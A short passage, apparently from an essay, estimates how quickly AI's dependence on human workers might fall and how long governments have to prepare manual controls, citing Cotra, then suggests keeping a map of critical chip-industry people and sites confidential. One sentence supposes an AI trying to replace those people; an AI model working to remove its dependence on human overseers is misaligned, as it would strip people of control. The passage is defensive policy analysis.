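That gives governments ten years if the number halves every year, but only two and a half if it halves every three months. A government that needed five years to train crews and install manual controls could safely wait until the number fell to one million at the slower rate, but would have to act at about a billion at the faster one. Cotra thinks AI needs tens of millions today, so at the faster rate it would already be too late to rely on a five-year programme.

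The map could also be misused. A list of the few people and places that keep the chip industry going would help anyone trying to shut it down, or an AI trying to replace them. Statistics offices could publish national totals and keep the names and locations confidential, as they already do with much of the data companies give them.
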